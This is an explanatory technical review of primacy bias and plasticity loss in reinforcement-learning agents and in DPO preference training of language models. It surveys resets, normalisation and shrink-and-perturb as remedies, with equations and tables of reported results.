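# Primacy bias and loss of plasticity in language models trained repeatedly on the same preference data, and periodic resets as a remedy

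## How language models learn from preferences, and why the data are reused

In machine learning, primacy bias is a neural network's tendency to overfit the first data it trains on, so that it learns less from later data. A related term, loss of plasticity, refers to a decline in the network's ability to learn from new data as training continues. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described the bias in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, and found that periodically resetting some or all of the network helped. Language models are now trained in a similar way, using judgements about which of two responses is better. Because these judgements are expensive, developers want to train on the same ones many times. Heavy reuse harms small agents that play video games or control simulated robots, but it is much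 less clear that it harms language models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, tested directly whether it does.

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but leaves them little control over how it answers. They gain some of that control later, through preference training. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control, as well as to recent machine learning.

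### One preference pair from start to finish

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a judge has marked as better. For example, a judge might compare two responses to the prompt "Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve pens cost?" One response splits the twelve pens into four lots of three and gets £8. The other multiplies twelve by two and gets £24.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three-phase pipeline in which such a pair is used. First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to reproduce good responses token by token. The fine-tuned model then produces two answers to each prompt, and human labellers say which they prefer. The developer uses these labels to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a numerical score. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in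 which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the £8 answer scores 2.0 and the £24 answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a labeller will choose the £8 answer about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

In the last phase, the language model writes new responses, called rollouts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to increase the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. The penalty matters because the reward model learned from responses of a certain kind, and its scores become unreliable when the language model's responses differ too much from those.

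Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the penalised problem: the best policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model as a chooser of outputs) multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this equation gives the score in terms of the policy:

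r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training lowers:

L_DPO = −E { log σ ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ) }

- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response (the "winner") and y_l the other one.
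- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to response y.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to the same response. Normally the reference is the SFT model.
- β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over the pairs in the dataset.

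At the first update the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss on every pair is −log ½, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the model is twice as likely as the reference to write the £8 answer and half as likely to write the £24 answer. With β at 0.1, the loss on that pair has fallen to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, and Lambert notes that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more.

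The loss limits the effect of repetition, but only weakly. It scales each pair's update to the parameters by a weight that starts at one half and shrinks as the model comes to rank the pair correctly. In the pen example, the weight falls to 0.47. Liu and colleagues ran DPO with β at 0.01, where the same change lowers the weight only to 0.497, so a second pass over the pair would change the parameters almost as much as the first.

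A second round of training starts with fresh rollouts. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the current model writes five responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become the new pair. If all five responses to the pen problem give the correct answer, £8, the model learns from whatever else separates the two in the pair, such as clearer working. They also replace the reference model with the current model after each round. The reference is then no longer the initial policy, which is the model at the start of preference training, so the loss no longer measures how far the model has moved in total.

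Preference data are on-policy when the responses come from the current model, and off-policy otherwise. In reinforcement learning, on-policy strictly means that the data for each update come from the most recent version of the policy. Lambert notes that the term is used more loosely for preference data, where responses from the same family of models count as on-policy. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset is off-policy in the strict sense from the second update onwards. Rounds of fresh rollouts bring it closer to on-policy training, but the model still learns from a fixed batch within each round, which is where Liu and colleagues see the risk of primacy bias.

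### Why developers reuse the data, and how to count reuse

Human labels are expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, typically with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. Labels also go out of date as the model changes, because the responses that people compared look less like the ones it now writes. A developer who wants on-policy data therefore has to keep buying new labels.

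Many developers avoid the expense of human labels by using synthetic preferences, in which a strong language model picks the better response. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and similar methods are now synthetic. The price of human labels is a weak reason to reuse these datasets, and the computation needed to generate responses matters more. With 8,000 prompts and five responses to each, one round of re-scoring requires generating 40,000 responses. Reuse does not always avoid this computation, since Liu and colleagues generate new responses every time they return to a batch. They reuse only the prompts and part of the initial data (the responses or preference pairs available before preference training began).

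Three different quantities describe how much reuse takes place:

- An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.
- The replay ratio, a term from reinforcement learning, is the number of gradient updates (small adjustments of the parameters) per step of new experience. An agent with a replay ratio of 9 makes nine updates each time it acts once in its environment.
- The replay number, as Liu and colleagues use it for language models, is the number of rounds of training on one batch of prompts before moving on to the next. Their default is 3.

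Liu and colleagues trained on about 8,000 mathematical pairs in batches of 128. One pass is therefore about 62.5 batches, or 63 updates with the last batch half full, and three passes take about 188 updates. The developer can run those updates as three epochs, in which case the pen problem comes back only after the model has trained on every other pair. With a replay number of 3 and one update per round, the model instead trains three times on the first batch before it trains on any of the second. Both schedules make the same number of updates, but the second repeats the earliest data before introducing the rest, which should favour primacy bias.

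The total number of updates is also small. In one experiment by Nikishin and colleagues, an agent made one update per step over nearly a million steps. A language model that makes 188 updates, with a small learning rate and after extensive pretraining, is in a very different situation. Results from agents can suggest what to look for in such a model, but they cannot establish what happens in it.

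### What the terms mean

Nikishin and colleagues define primacy bias as "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning process". They took the name from research on human learning, and Liu and colleagues use the same definition for language models. A model that has memorised its first batch has overfitted, but it shows primacy bias only if this overfitting makes it learn less from later batches.

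What counts as "initial" also depends on the starting point. For Liu and colleagues, the initial experience is the first preference data. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, start earlier and ask whether pretraining itself harms later learning in image classifiers. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports signs of plasticity loss after long ordinary pretraining, so a language model may already have lost some plasticity before preference training begins.

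Some writers on language models also use "primacy bias" to mean a model's tendency to favour whatever comes first in its prompt, such as the first option in a multiple-choice question. This unrelated effect concerns position within a single input rather than the order of training data.

Plasticity is harder to define. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found no agreed definition in the literature. They proposed comparing the loss a network reaches on a new task with the loss a randomly initialised network reaches on the same task. This works for small agents but poorly for language models, because a random network could not learn to write a sentence from 8,000 preference pairs, and almost any pretrained model would look plastic by comparison.

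An earlier measure, from *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023), suits this case better. Clare Lyle and colleagues take a network's parameters at some point in training, optimise them on a range of new learning problems, and record the average final loss. They repeat this with the parameters from the start of training. If the later parameters lead to a higher average final loss, the network has lost plasticity. For preference training, the natural starting point is the initial policy. Under this definition, loss of plasticity can be temporary. Lyle and colleagues observe in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) that a network can enter a region where learning is slow and later leave it.

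Researchers also disagree about what counts as failing to learn. Berariu and colleagues distinguish a network that can no longer fit new data, one that fits them more slowly, and one that fits them fully but then does worse on unseen examples. The first two look much the same when the number of updates is fixed, so both count as loss of trainability, meaning that the network can no longer fit new data as well as before. The third is called loss of generalisation.

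A network's ability to fit new data and its ability to generalise do not always improve together. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that layer normalisation, a standard rescaling of a network's internal signals, restored training performance but had inconsistent effects on generalisation. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) explains that a network must be able to update to learn anything it could transfer, but that being able to update does not guarantee transfer. The terminology is also unsettled. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines plasticity loss by training loss alone, whereas *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) evaluates generalisation as well. Readers therefore need to know what the researchers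 measured before they can interpret a claim that a method "preserves plasticity".

### Telling the failures apart

Suppose a developer has an early batch of shopping problems, like the one about pens, and a later batch about average speeds. One copy of the model trains on the shopping batch for many rounds. A second copy, the control, trains on it once. Both then train on the speed batch for the same length of time, with the same reference model. Different kinds of failure in the heavily trained copy would produce different results.

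| Failure | What the tests would show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | It ranks the shopping pairs from training almost perfectly but does badly on new shopping problems. |
| Loss of trainability | Its loss on the speed pairs stays above the control's. |
| Loss of generalisation | Its loss on the speed pairs falls as low as the control's, but it solves fewer new speed problems. |
| Catastrophic forgetting | It learns the speed problems well but can no longer do something it could do before, such as translate French. |
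| Over-optimisation | Its reward-model scores keep rising while its answers get worse, perhaps because the reward model favours long working. |

Primacy bias would appear as overfitting on the shopping batch, followed by a loss of trainability or generalisation on the speed batch. With forgetting, the model learns the new batch well but gets worse at what it learned earlier, and this can happen to a great extent even in a very plastic network.

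Over-optimisation also differs in that a model can exploit a flawed reward model without repeated data, even when every prompt is new. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is partly meant to limit this. Resetting the parameters might also reduce the damage by bringing the model back towards the reference. If so, a better score after a reset would not show whether plasticity had improved.

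One run can have several of these failures, and a single benchmark score at the end of training cannot distinguish them. If the heavily trained copy scores badly on speed problems, it may have failed to fit the new data, or it may have fitted them and generalised poorly. The developer needs the control, the training loss on the speed pairs and a test on unseen problems to tell which happened.

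## Primacy bias in reinforcement learning agents, and resets as a remedy

Small agents take little compute to train, so researchers can run controlled comparisons like these by training dozens from scratch and changing one thing at a time. Nikishin and colleagues did much of their work with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots. A SAC agent has two main parts, both neural networks. The actor chooses an action in each state. The critic estimates the value of that action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. After every step, the agent stores a transition (the state, its action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer, and it trains on random batches from that buffer.

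### Two experiments on a simulated robot

In their priming experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained agents to make a four-legged robot run. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. An otherwise identical agent collected 100 transitions and made 100,000 updates on those alone before it resumed normal training. It then collected and trained on almost a million new transitions but never recovered.

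The test is deliberately extreme. With batches of 256, the primed agent would draw each of its 100 transitions about 256,000 times before it saw any new ones. Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that no practical implementation would train like this. The experiment shows that enough early training can ruin later learning, but not how much early training that takes.

Nikishin and colleagues found that an agent can fail because it cannot learn from its data, even when the data are good enough. An agent collects its own data, so one that cannot run may have no examples of running in its buffer, and perhaps nothing worth learning from. To test whether this explained the failure, they took the buffer of a SAC agent that made nine updates per step and performed poorly on the same task, and gave it to a new, randomly initialised agent. The new agent, also trained with nine updates per step, improved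 quickly and approached the best possible performance.

This result shows that the problem is in the old network, but not what is wrong with it. Nikishin and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting on early data, but other researchers have since disputed that explanation.

### Why the earliest data weigh more

An agent with a replay buffer trains on its early data more than on its later data, even if it samples at random. Suppose it stores one transition per step, never deletes any, and samples uniformly. At step t the buffer holds t transitions. The agent makes R updates at that step (R is the replay ratio), each on a batch of b transitions, so it draws any particular transition Rb/t times on average. Transition i is available from step i until the final step, T. Adding up the draws over those steps gives:

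draws(i) ≈ Rb/i + Rb/(i+1) + … + Rb/T ≈ R · b · ln(T/i)

With R = 1, b = 256 and T = 1,000,000, the agent draws transition 100 about 2,360 times and transition 500,000 about 177 times. The average over all transitions is 256 draws. The first tenth of the data accounts for about a third of all draws.

A higher replay ratio multiplies all these counts by the same factor, so the early data keep the same share. But the agent also trains far more while the buffer is still small. By the time an agent with one update per step has collected 1,000 transitions, it has drawn transition 100 about 590 times. With 32 updates per step, it has drawn that transition nearly 19,000 times, although its data still cover only the first 1,000 steps.

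In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) name this imbalance as the basic source of primacy bias. But it cannot be the only reason that resets help. Nikishin and colleagues found that resets also improved two other agents, DrQ and SPR. DrQ learns from camera images and keeps only its latest 100,000 transitions. With the same R and b as before, a buffer of this size lowers the count for transition 100 to about 1,770, compared with 256 for a typical later transition. SPR plays Atari video games and samples transitions by priority instead of uniformly.

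DPO on a fixed dataset trains on every pair equally often, so it has no such imbalance. Early pairs can have more influence only because the model trains on them first.

### What a reset changes and what it keeps

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to reinitialise the last few layers of the agent's networks at fixed intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Training then continues as normal, with no special phase in which the new layers catch up. The number of layers depends on the agent:

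| Agent | Tasks | Layers reset | Interval (steps) | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 10 control tasks, from the robot's physical state | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks, from images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The Atari scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1, while the control scores are total rewards out of a possible 1,000. All of them are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of extreme results. This matters on Atari because more than half of the improvement in SPR's ordinary mean comes from one game, Up N Down, where resets raised its raw score from about 8,900 to 60,200. The 95% confidence intervals with and without resets are clearly separate for SPR and DrQ but overlap for SAC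 (389 to 609 without resets, 549 to 753 with them).

The benefit also varies between tasks. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, SAC already succeeded reliably, and resets only caused brief dips in performance. On harder tasks, such as making a humanoid run, the agent returned to its previous level after a reset and then passed it.

Nikishin and colleagues ran several checks to narrow down why resets work. DrQ did almost as well when each reset restored its original random weights, so unlucky starting weights do not explain the benefit. Resetting the optimiser's running averages made almost no difference. Reinitialising a random half of the weights was no better than reinitialising the last layers, and sometimes worse. A single reset was enough on some tasks, but others needed several, and Nikishin and colleagues recommend between three and ten over a training run.

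Keeping the replay buffer was essential. When its buffer was emptied at each reset, DrQ had to learn almost from scratch. A full buffer contains everything the agent has experienced, so new layers can relearn the old skill quickly, often within a few thousand steps. For the same reason, the reset must not destroy knowledge that the agent cannot easily recover. On Atari, much of that knowledge is in the layers that process the image, and resetting the whole SPR network noticeably harmed the agent.

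Preference data cannot retrain a language model after a reset as the replay buffer retrains an agent, because a few thousand pairs contain very little of what the model learned in pretraining. A developer therefore has to reset the model to an earlier trained state instead of to random values.

Nikishin and colleagues found that two common methods against overfitting did not work as substitutes for resets, which limit how far an agent can fit its early data. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered SAC's score from 501 to 219 and DrQ's from 569 to 492. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, lowered them to 412 and 463. These are the best results from several strengths of each method. They also repeated the priming experiment with eleven strengths of L2 regularisation, and none enabled the agent to recover.

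### Resets and the replay ratio

The scores above compare each method at its own best settings. Nikishin and colleagues also ran SAC at five replay ratios, which gives a clearer picture of when resets help:

| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Without resets, SAC does best with the least data reuse and learns almost nothing at 256 updates per step. With resets, its score rises until about 32 updates per step and then falls slowly. At one update per step, resets seem to lower the score, although the confidence intervals overlap.

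Resets more than double the score at 32 updates per step, but this overstates their benefit because heavy reuse has already damaged the agent. For a developer who can choose the replay ratio, the relevant comparison is 651 with 500, an improvement of 30%. Resets are useful mainly because they let an agent benefit from heavy reuse. A language model that trains on its data only a few times may be closer to the first row of the table than to the third.

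The benefit of resets depends on the replay ratio and also on n, the number of steps over which an agent adds up actual rewards before using the critic's estimate. A larger n makes the training targets noisier. For SPR, resets did not improve performance at n = 3 but improved it by up to 40% at n = 20. Nikishin and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that an agent with noisy targets overfits its early data more easily.

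D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, built agents around this effect, with an order of magnitude more updates than usual. They reset the agents after a fixed number of updates instead of a fixed number of steps. Kim and colleagues follow the same rule. In their example, an agent resets every 400,000 steps at a replay ratio of 1 and every 100,000 steps at a ratio of 4. D'Oro and colleagues reason that each update uses up some of a network's ability to learn and generalise. At a high replay ratio, an agent exhausts this ability before it has collected enough data, so it needs resets more often.

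Their version of SAC makes 32 updates per step and resets every parameter, according to *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024). For Atari, they modified SPR to reset the last layers completely and move the image-processing layers 20% of the way towards random values (a form of "shrink and perturb"). The modified agent could make 16 updates per step without losing performance.

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, applied the method to a much larger network. Their agent, BBF, played each Atari game for 100,000 steps, or about two hours, and its interquartile mean score was above the human level. It made eight updates per step and reset every 40,000 updates, or about 20 times per run. They found that moving the image-processing layers 50% of the way towards random values worked better than moving them 20%. They suggest that larger networks may need more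 regularisation because their training loss falls faster.

BBF also used weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update, and this helped more at higher replay ratios. L2 regularisation, which is similar, had failed as a substitute for resets in Nikishin and colleagues' tests, but limiting the weights can apparently still help when combined with resets.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage of resets is temporary. Schwarzer and colleagues trained SPR and the version modified by D'Oro and colleagues for a million steps, ten times the usual length, with two updates per step. The modified agent's lead had faded by the end. Nikishin and colleagues had found that resets still helped SPR with twice the usual data. Resets may therefore mostly speed up learning when data are scarce, at least at low replay ratios. BBF kept its lead over both agents throughout, but it differs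 from them in many ways besides its resets.

### Overfitting or runaway value estimates

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that these agents fail because they overfit. They repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger has to spin an object. Their agents collected 1,000 transitions and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before normal training began. More priming delayed learning longer, but many agents did eventually learn. During priming, the critic's value estimates had grown unrealistically large, and the agent had to unlearn them first.

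To see how this can happen, consider how a critic learns. It adjusts its estimate for an action towards a target:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

- r is the reward the agent received.
- γ is the discount factor, here 0.99, which makes later rewards count for less.
- s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the actor would now choose there.
- Q(s′, a′) is the critic's own estimate of the value of that action.

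Suppose the true value of a′ is 40, but the agent has never tried a′ in that state and the critic estimates it at 60. With a reward of 0.5, the target should be 40.1 but is 59.9, so training raises the critic's estimate for the earlier action. The actor, which is trained to choose actions with high estimates, shifts towards those the critic overrates, and this raises the next targets further. Normally the agent would soon try a′, and the resulting data would correct the estimate. During priming it collects no new data, so the error can grow. Rewards on these tasks never exceed 1 per step, so true values cannot exceed 100 and any higher estimate must be wrong.

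SAC's standard protection against this is to train two critics and use the lower estimate, but Hussing and colleagues found that it was not enough. When they penalised the actor during priming for choosing actions unlike those in the buffer, the estimates still diverged, but much less. They suspect that Adam, the usual optimiser, also contributes, because its running averages of past gradients can carry an error further, but they describe their evidence as preliminary.

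Hussing and colleagues' best argument against overfitting is that the agent's value estimates were badly wrong even on the transitions it trained on. An overfitted agent would have accurate estimates for those transitions and poor ones elsewhere. The estimates were also wrong on training data in normal training on a humanoid task with 32 updates per step, where the critic's loss became very large. The values diverged at arbitrary points in the run, not only near the beginning, which is also hard to explain as an effect of early data.

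Their remedy is to divide the vector of internal signals entering the critic's last layer by its length, so that it always has length 1. Only the last layer can then make an estimate large. With this change, an agent started learning immediately after 100,000 priming updates, and its value estimates were about the right size. On a benchmark of control tasks, the normalised agent with 8 updates per step and no resets matched the average performance of an ordinary agent with 32 updates per step and resets.

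The two accounts are closer than they seem. Nikishin and colleagues had already seen DrQ's value estimates diverge and fail to return to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps, and reported that resets solved the problem. Their definition of primacy bias is also broad enough to include damage from diverging estimates. But Hussing and colleagues challenge their explanation, and with it the idea that an agent has to discard what it has learned in order to recover.

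The priming results also do not strictly contradict each other. Hussing and colleagues gave their agents ten times as many transitions and an easier task, and some of their agents still became stuck. L2 regularisation, which had not helped on the running task, reduced the damage on theirs. Dropout also reduced the damage and restored much of the final performance.

Hussing and colleagues conclude that divergence is a major cause of the problem, but perhaps not the only one. The normalised agent performed slightly worse with 32 updates per step than with 8. Resetting its actor recovered much of that loss, even though the actor does not estimate values. Resetting both the actor and the critic gave the best average scores of any method in the comparison.

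They also found that resets did not help on a set of difficult tasks with a simulated dog, where an ordinary agent with resets did no better than one acting at random. The normalised agent learned all of these tasks well with only one update per step. Resets allow an agent to make better use of the data in its buffer, but the buffer holds little useful data if the agent has never earned any reward.

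### What could apply to DPO

DPO trains no critic. The preference labels and the reference model are fixed before training starts, so no target in the loss depends on the model's current estimates. DPO on a fixed dataset therefore has no counterpart to the cycle that inflates a critic's values. That cycle is the best-supported explanation for the failure of SAC agents, so its absence weakens any argument that language models must suffer from primacy bias because those agents do.

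Some RLHF algorithms do train a critic. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, learns to estimate the value of each state and uses those estimates in its own targets, so the explanation of Hussing and colleagues could apply to it more directly.

A few parts of their account might still be relevant to DPO. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative, and repeated updates on one batch produce similar gradients, which accumulate in the optimizer's running averages. The DPO loss also has no finite minimum, because the model can always lower it by widening the gap between the two log ratios. With β at 0.01, that gap has to reach 100 before a pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.27. But the push to widen the gap always weakens as the gap grows, whereas a runaway critic's estimates raise its own targets.

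Untried actions also have a parallel in DPO. When DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the lost probability moves to other responses, which may not appear in the data. Nothing in a fixed dataset corrects this. If the developer generates fresh rollouts, some of those responses become training data, scored by the reward model. The model may then learn to exploit a mistake in the reward model, but the mistake does not grow as training continues, because the reward model stays the same. This would be over-optimisation, which fresh human labels could correct.

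Liu and colleagues replace the reference model after every round, which returns every pair's weight to one half. This brings back a limited kind of moving target, but the labels still come from outside the model.

Hussing and colleagues' main diagnostic would work for language models too. If a heavily trained model learns poorly from new preference pairs, the developer can check its loss on the early ones. A very low loss would suggest overfitting, and a high or unstable loss would suggest that the optimisation itself had failed.

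### The drop in performance after a reset

An agent with newly initialised layers acts badly until it has retrained them. This wastes a little time in a simulation, but it could be dangerous in a self-driving car, as Kim and colleagues point out. They add that ordinary resets work well only at high replay ratios, which require a lot of computation, and can fail on tasks that need extensive exploration, such as navigating a grid of rooms.

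Kim and colleagues' solution is to train several agents on one shared buffer and reset them in turn. Two agents that each reset every 200,000 steps, for example, reset 100,000 steps apart. At each step, every agent proposes an action. The critic that has gone longest without a reset estimates the value of each proposal, and the system picks one at random, favoring those with higher estimates. A newly reset agent mostly proposes poor actions, so the system seldom picks them until the agent has retrained. In tests on control tasks, Atari games and grid navigation, this ensemble outperformed both the original algorithms and ordinary resets, even at low replay ratios.

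The ensemble can still occasionally choose an action from an untrained agent. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2025) prevents this by using two networks that take turns. One acts while the other only learns, using the shared buffer. At each switch, the learning network takes over, and the one that was acting is reset to random values and starts learning in the background. The networks switch every 100,000 steps with one update per step, and every 25,000 steps with four.

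Maheshwari and colleagues compared AltNet with plain SAC, ordinary resets and the ensemble on four control tasks, with one and with four updates per step. They measured average reward over the whole run, so every drop along the way lowers the score. They counted one method as better than another only if the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. By this criterion, AltNet beat ordinary resets on all four tasks with one update per step, but on only one task with four updates. It beat the ensemble in only two of the eight comparisons. For one of the other six, a walking task, the paper reports two different averages for the ensemble (643 and 457), so the size of AltNet's lead there is uncertain.

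Their further tests support Nikishin and colleagues on two points. AltNet did worse when they cut the buffer from a million transitions to 400,000, so it too depends on keeping old data. Its performance also declined when they stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, though it had nearly stopped improving by then. AltNet performed about as well with two smaller networks that together had as many parameters as plain SAC, so its success did not come from extra parameters.

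One experiment by Maheshwari and colleagues is closer to preference training because it used PPO, which learns only from its newest data and keeps no replay buffer. Over ten million training steps on a task with a simulated ant, PPO's performance rose to a moderate level and then fell. Ordinary resets made performance collapse because the agent had no old data to relearn from. AltNet reached nearly twice PPO's performance and stayed there because its second network had been learning from the same new data while the first one acted. A language model that moves from one batch of prompts to the next is in a similar position to PPO, so something other than a buffer has to preserve its abilities through a reset.

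### Whether normalised networks still need resets

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly built normalisation into the networks, which may make resets unnecessary. *R2R2* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from 11 control tasks. They trained several agents without resets, using 1 and 20 updates per step, and compared each agent's score at 20 with its score at 1.

The score of SimbaV2, a heavily normalised design from 2025, rose from 1.00 to 1.20 with 20 updates per step. In Nikishin and colleagues' tests, plain SAC scored 40% lower with 32 updates per step than with 1. A modern agent can therefore benefit from heavy data reuse without resets. SimbaV2's gain came entirely from the seven harder tasks, where it reached 1.31, while its score on the other four stayed at 1.01.

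The type of normalisation seems to matter. TD7, an agent that also learns to predict its own next internal state, scored 1.02 with 20 updates per step. When Song and colleagues added layer normalisation to its state encoder, its score with 20 updates fell to 0.88 of its score with 1 update. They attribute this to damage in the network's internal representation of the state, which layer normalisation did not prevent. Adding their own method, which discourages different units from carrying the same information, raised the score to 1.10.

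None of these agents was also tested with resets, so the results do not show whether resets would have improved them further. Hussing and colleagues' normalised agent still gained from resets at 32 updates per step, but its design is simpler than SimbaV2's. Language models contain normalisation layers throughout, so they are more like these newer agents than the plain networks in which Nikishin and colleagues found primacy bias. However, the fall in TD7's score is a reason not to assume that those layers are enough to protect language models.

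## What changes inside a network that learns less and less

Resets discard so much at once that it is hard to tell from their success what was wrong with the old network. Researchers have proposed several causes: units that stop responding, features that become redundant, a loss surface that is harder to descend, weights that grow too large, and features that stop changing. Most of these are measurable during training, and many get worse as plasticity falls. But much else changes as a network trains, so a quantity that worsens at the same time need not be the cause. Better evidence comes from changing one quantity, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the network learns well again.

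### Warm-starting: similar harm without reinforcement learning

An agent's data and its targets both change as it learns, which makes any failure hard to trace. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, removed both complications by using ordinary sets of labelled images. They trained a network on a random half of the images until it had learned them, and then continued on the full set. Starting from trained weights in this way is called warm-starting. For comparison, they trained another network on the full set from random weights. The two reached similar training losses, but the warm-started network usually did worse on images it had not seen:

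| Network | Images | Random start (% correct) | Warm start (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 18 layers | CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet, 18 layers | CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet, 18 layers | SVHN | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Plain network, 3 layers | CIFAR-10 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Plain network, 3 layers | SVHN | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 33.3 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and all these runs used Adam. Both halves of the data came from the same source, so the loss of generalisation does not depend on a change of task or on reinforcement learning. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and whose loss has no separate local minima, was hardly affected.

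Even a few epochs on the half set lowered the final accuracy. Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes that closed the gap, but those networks took about as long to train as new ones and ended with weights that bore little relation to their starting values. The usual penalties against overfitting, including L2 regularisation, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Their own remedy, shrink and perturb, changes every weight before each new round of training:

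W ← λW + noise

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and the noise is small and random. Setting λ = 1 with no noise gives an ordinary warm start, while λ = 0 gives a fresh start. In a test where images arrived 1,000 at a time, λ = 0.6 with a little noise was as accurate as starting afresh each time new images arrived, and training was much faster.

Ash and Adams explain this through the gradients. A trained network makes almost no error on its old images, so those images produce almost no gradient and the new ones dominate the updates. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about the old images while mostly preserving its predictions. If a network has L layers, no biases and ReLU activations, which replace negative signals with zero, multiplying all its weights by λ multiplies its outputs by λ^L. Shrinking therefore keeps the ranking of the classes but narrows the gaps between them.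 With three layers and λ = 0.6, the factor is 0.216. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 10, the lead falls to 2.16, and the probability of the wrong class rises from about 0.00005 to 0.10. The old image then contributes to the gradient again, so training can move toward weights that fit both old and new images.

Networks with normalisation do not follow this formula exactly, but the ResNet stayed accurate under all but extreme shrinking. Adding only noise damaged what the network had learned if there was enough of it to balance the gradients, and shrinking only the last layer did not solve the problem.

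Warm-starting sometimes helps. Ash and Adams trained a network on one set of images and then on varying fractions of another. When the new set was small, the warm start often did better, and the fresh start tended to catch up or overtake it as the new set grew. A developer with 8,000 preference pairs has far too little data for a fresh start to catch up, so these results are no reason to avoid starting from a pretrained language model.

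### Thousands of tasks or a single change

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues followed networks for much longer in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to a new pair, continuing through thousands of pairs of similar difficulty. In the early tasks, it reached up to 88% accuracy on unseen images. By the 2,000th task, it did worse than a linear network at some of the learning rates shown and little better at the others.

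Their networks also lost plasticity when they used more modern methods. An 18-layer ResNet with batch normalisation, L2 regularisation and data augmentation was trained on five classes of CIFAR-100, and then five more were added at a time. At first it was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes, so its earlier training was helping. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained network's.

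These runs are very long. Each pair of photographs took 3,000 updates, so 2,000 tasks took six million, compared with about 188 in the preference run described earlier. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur over a few tasks.

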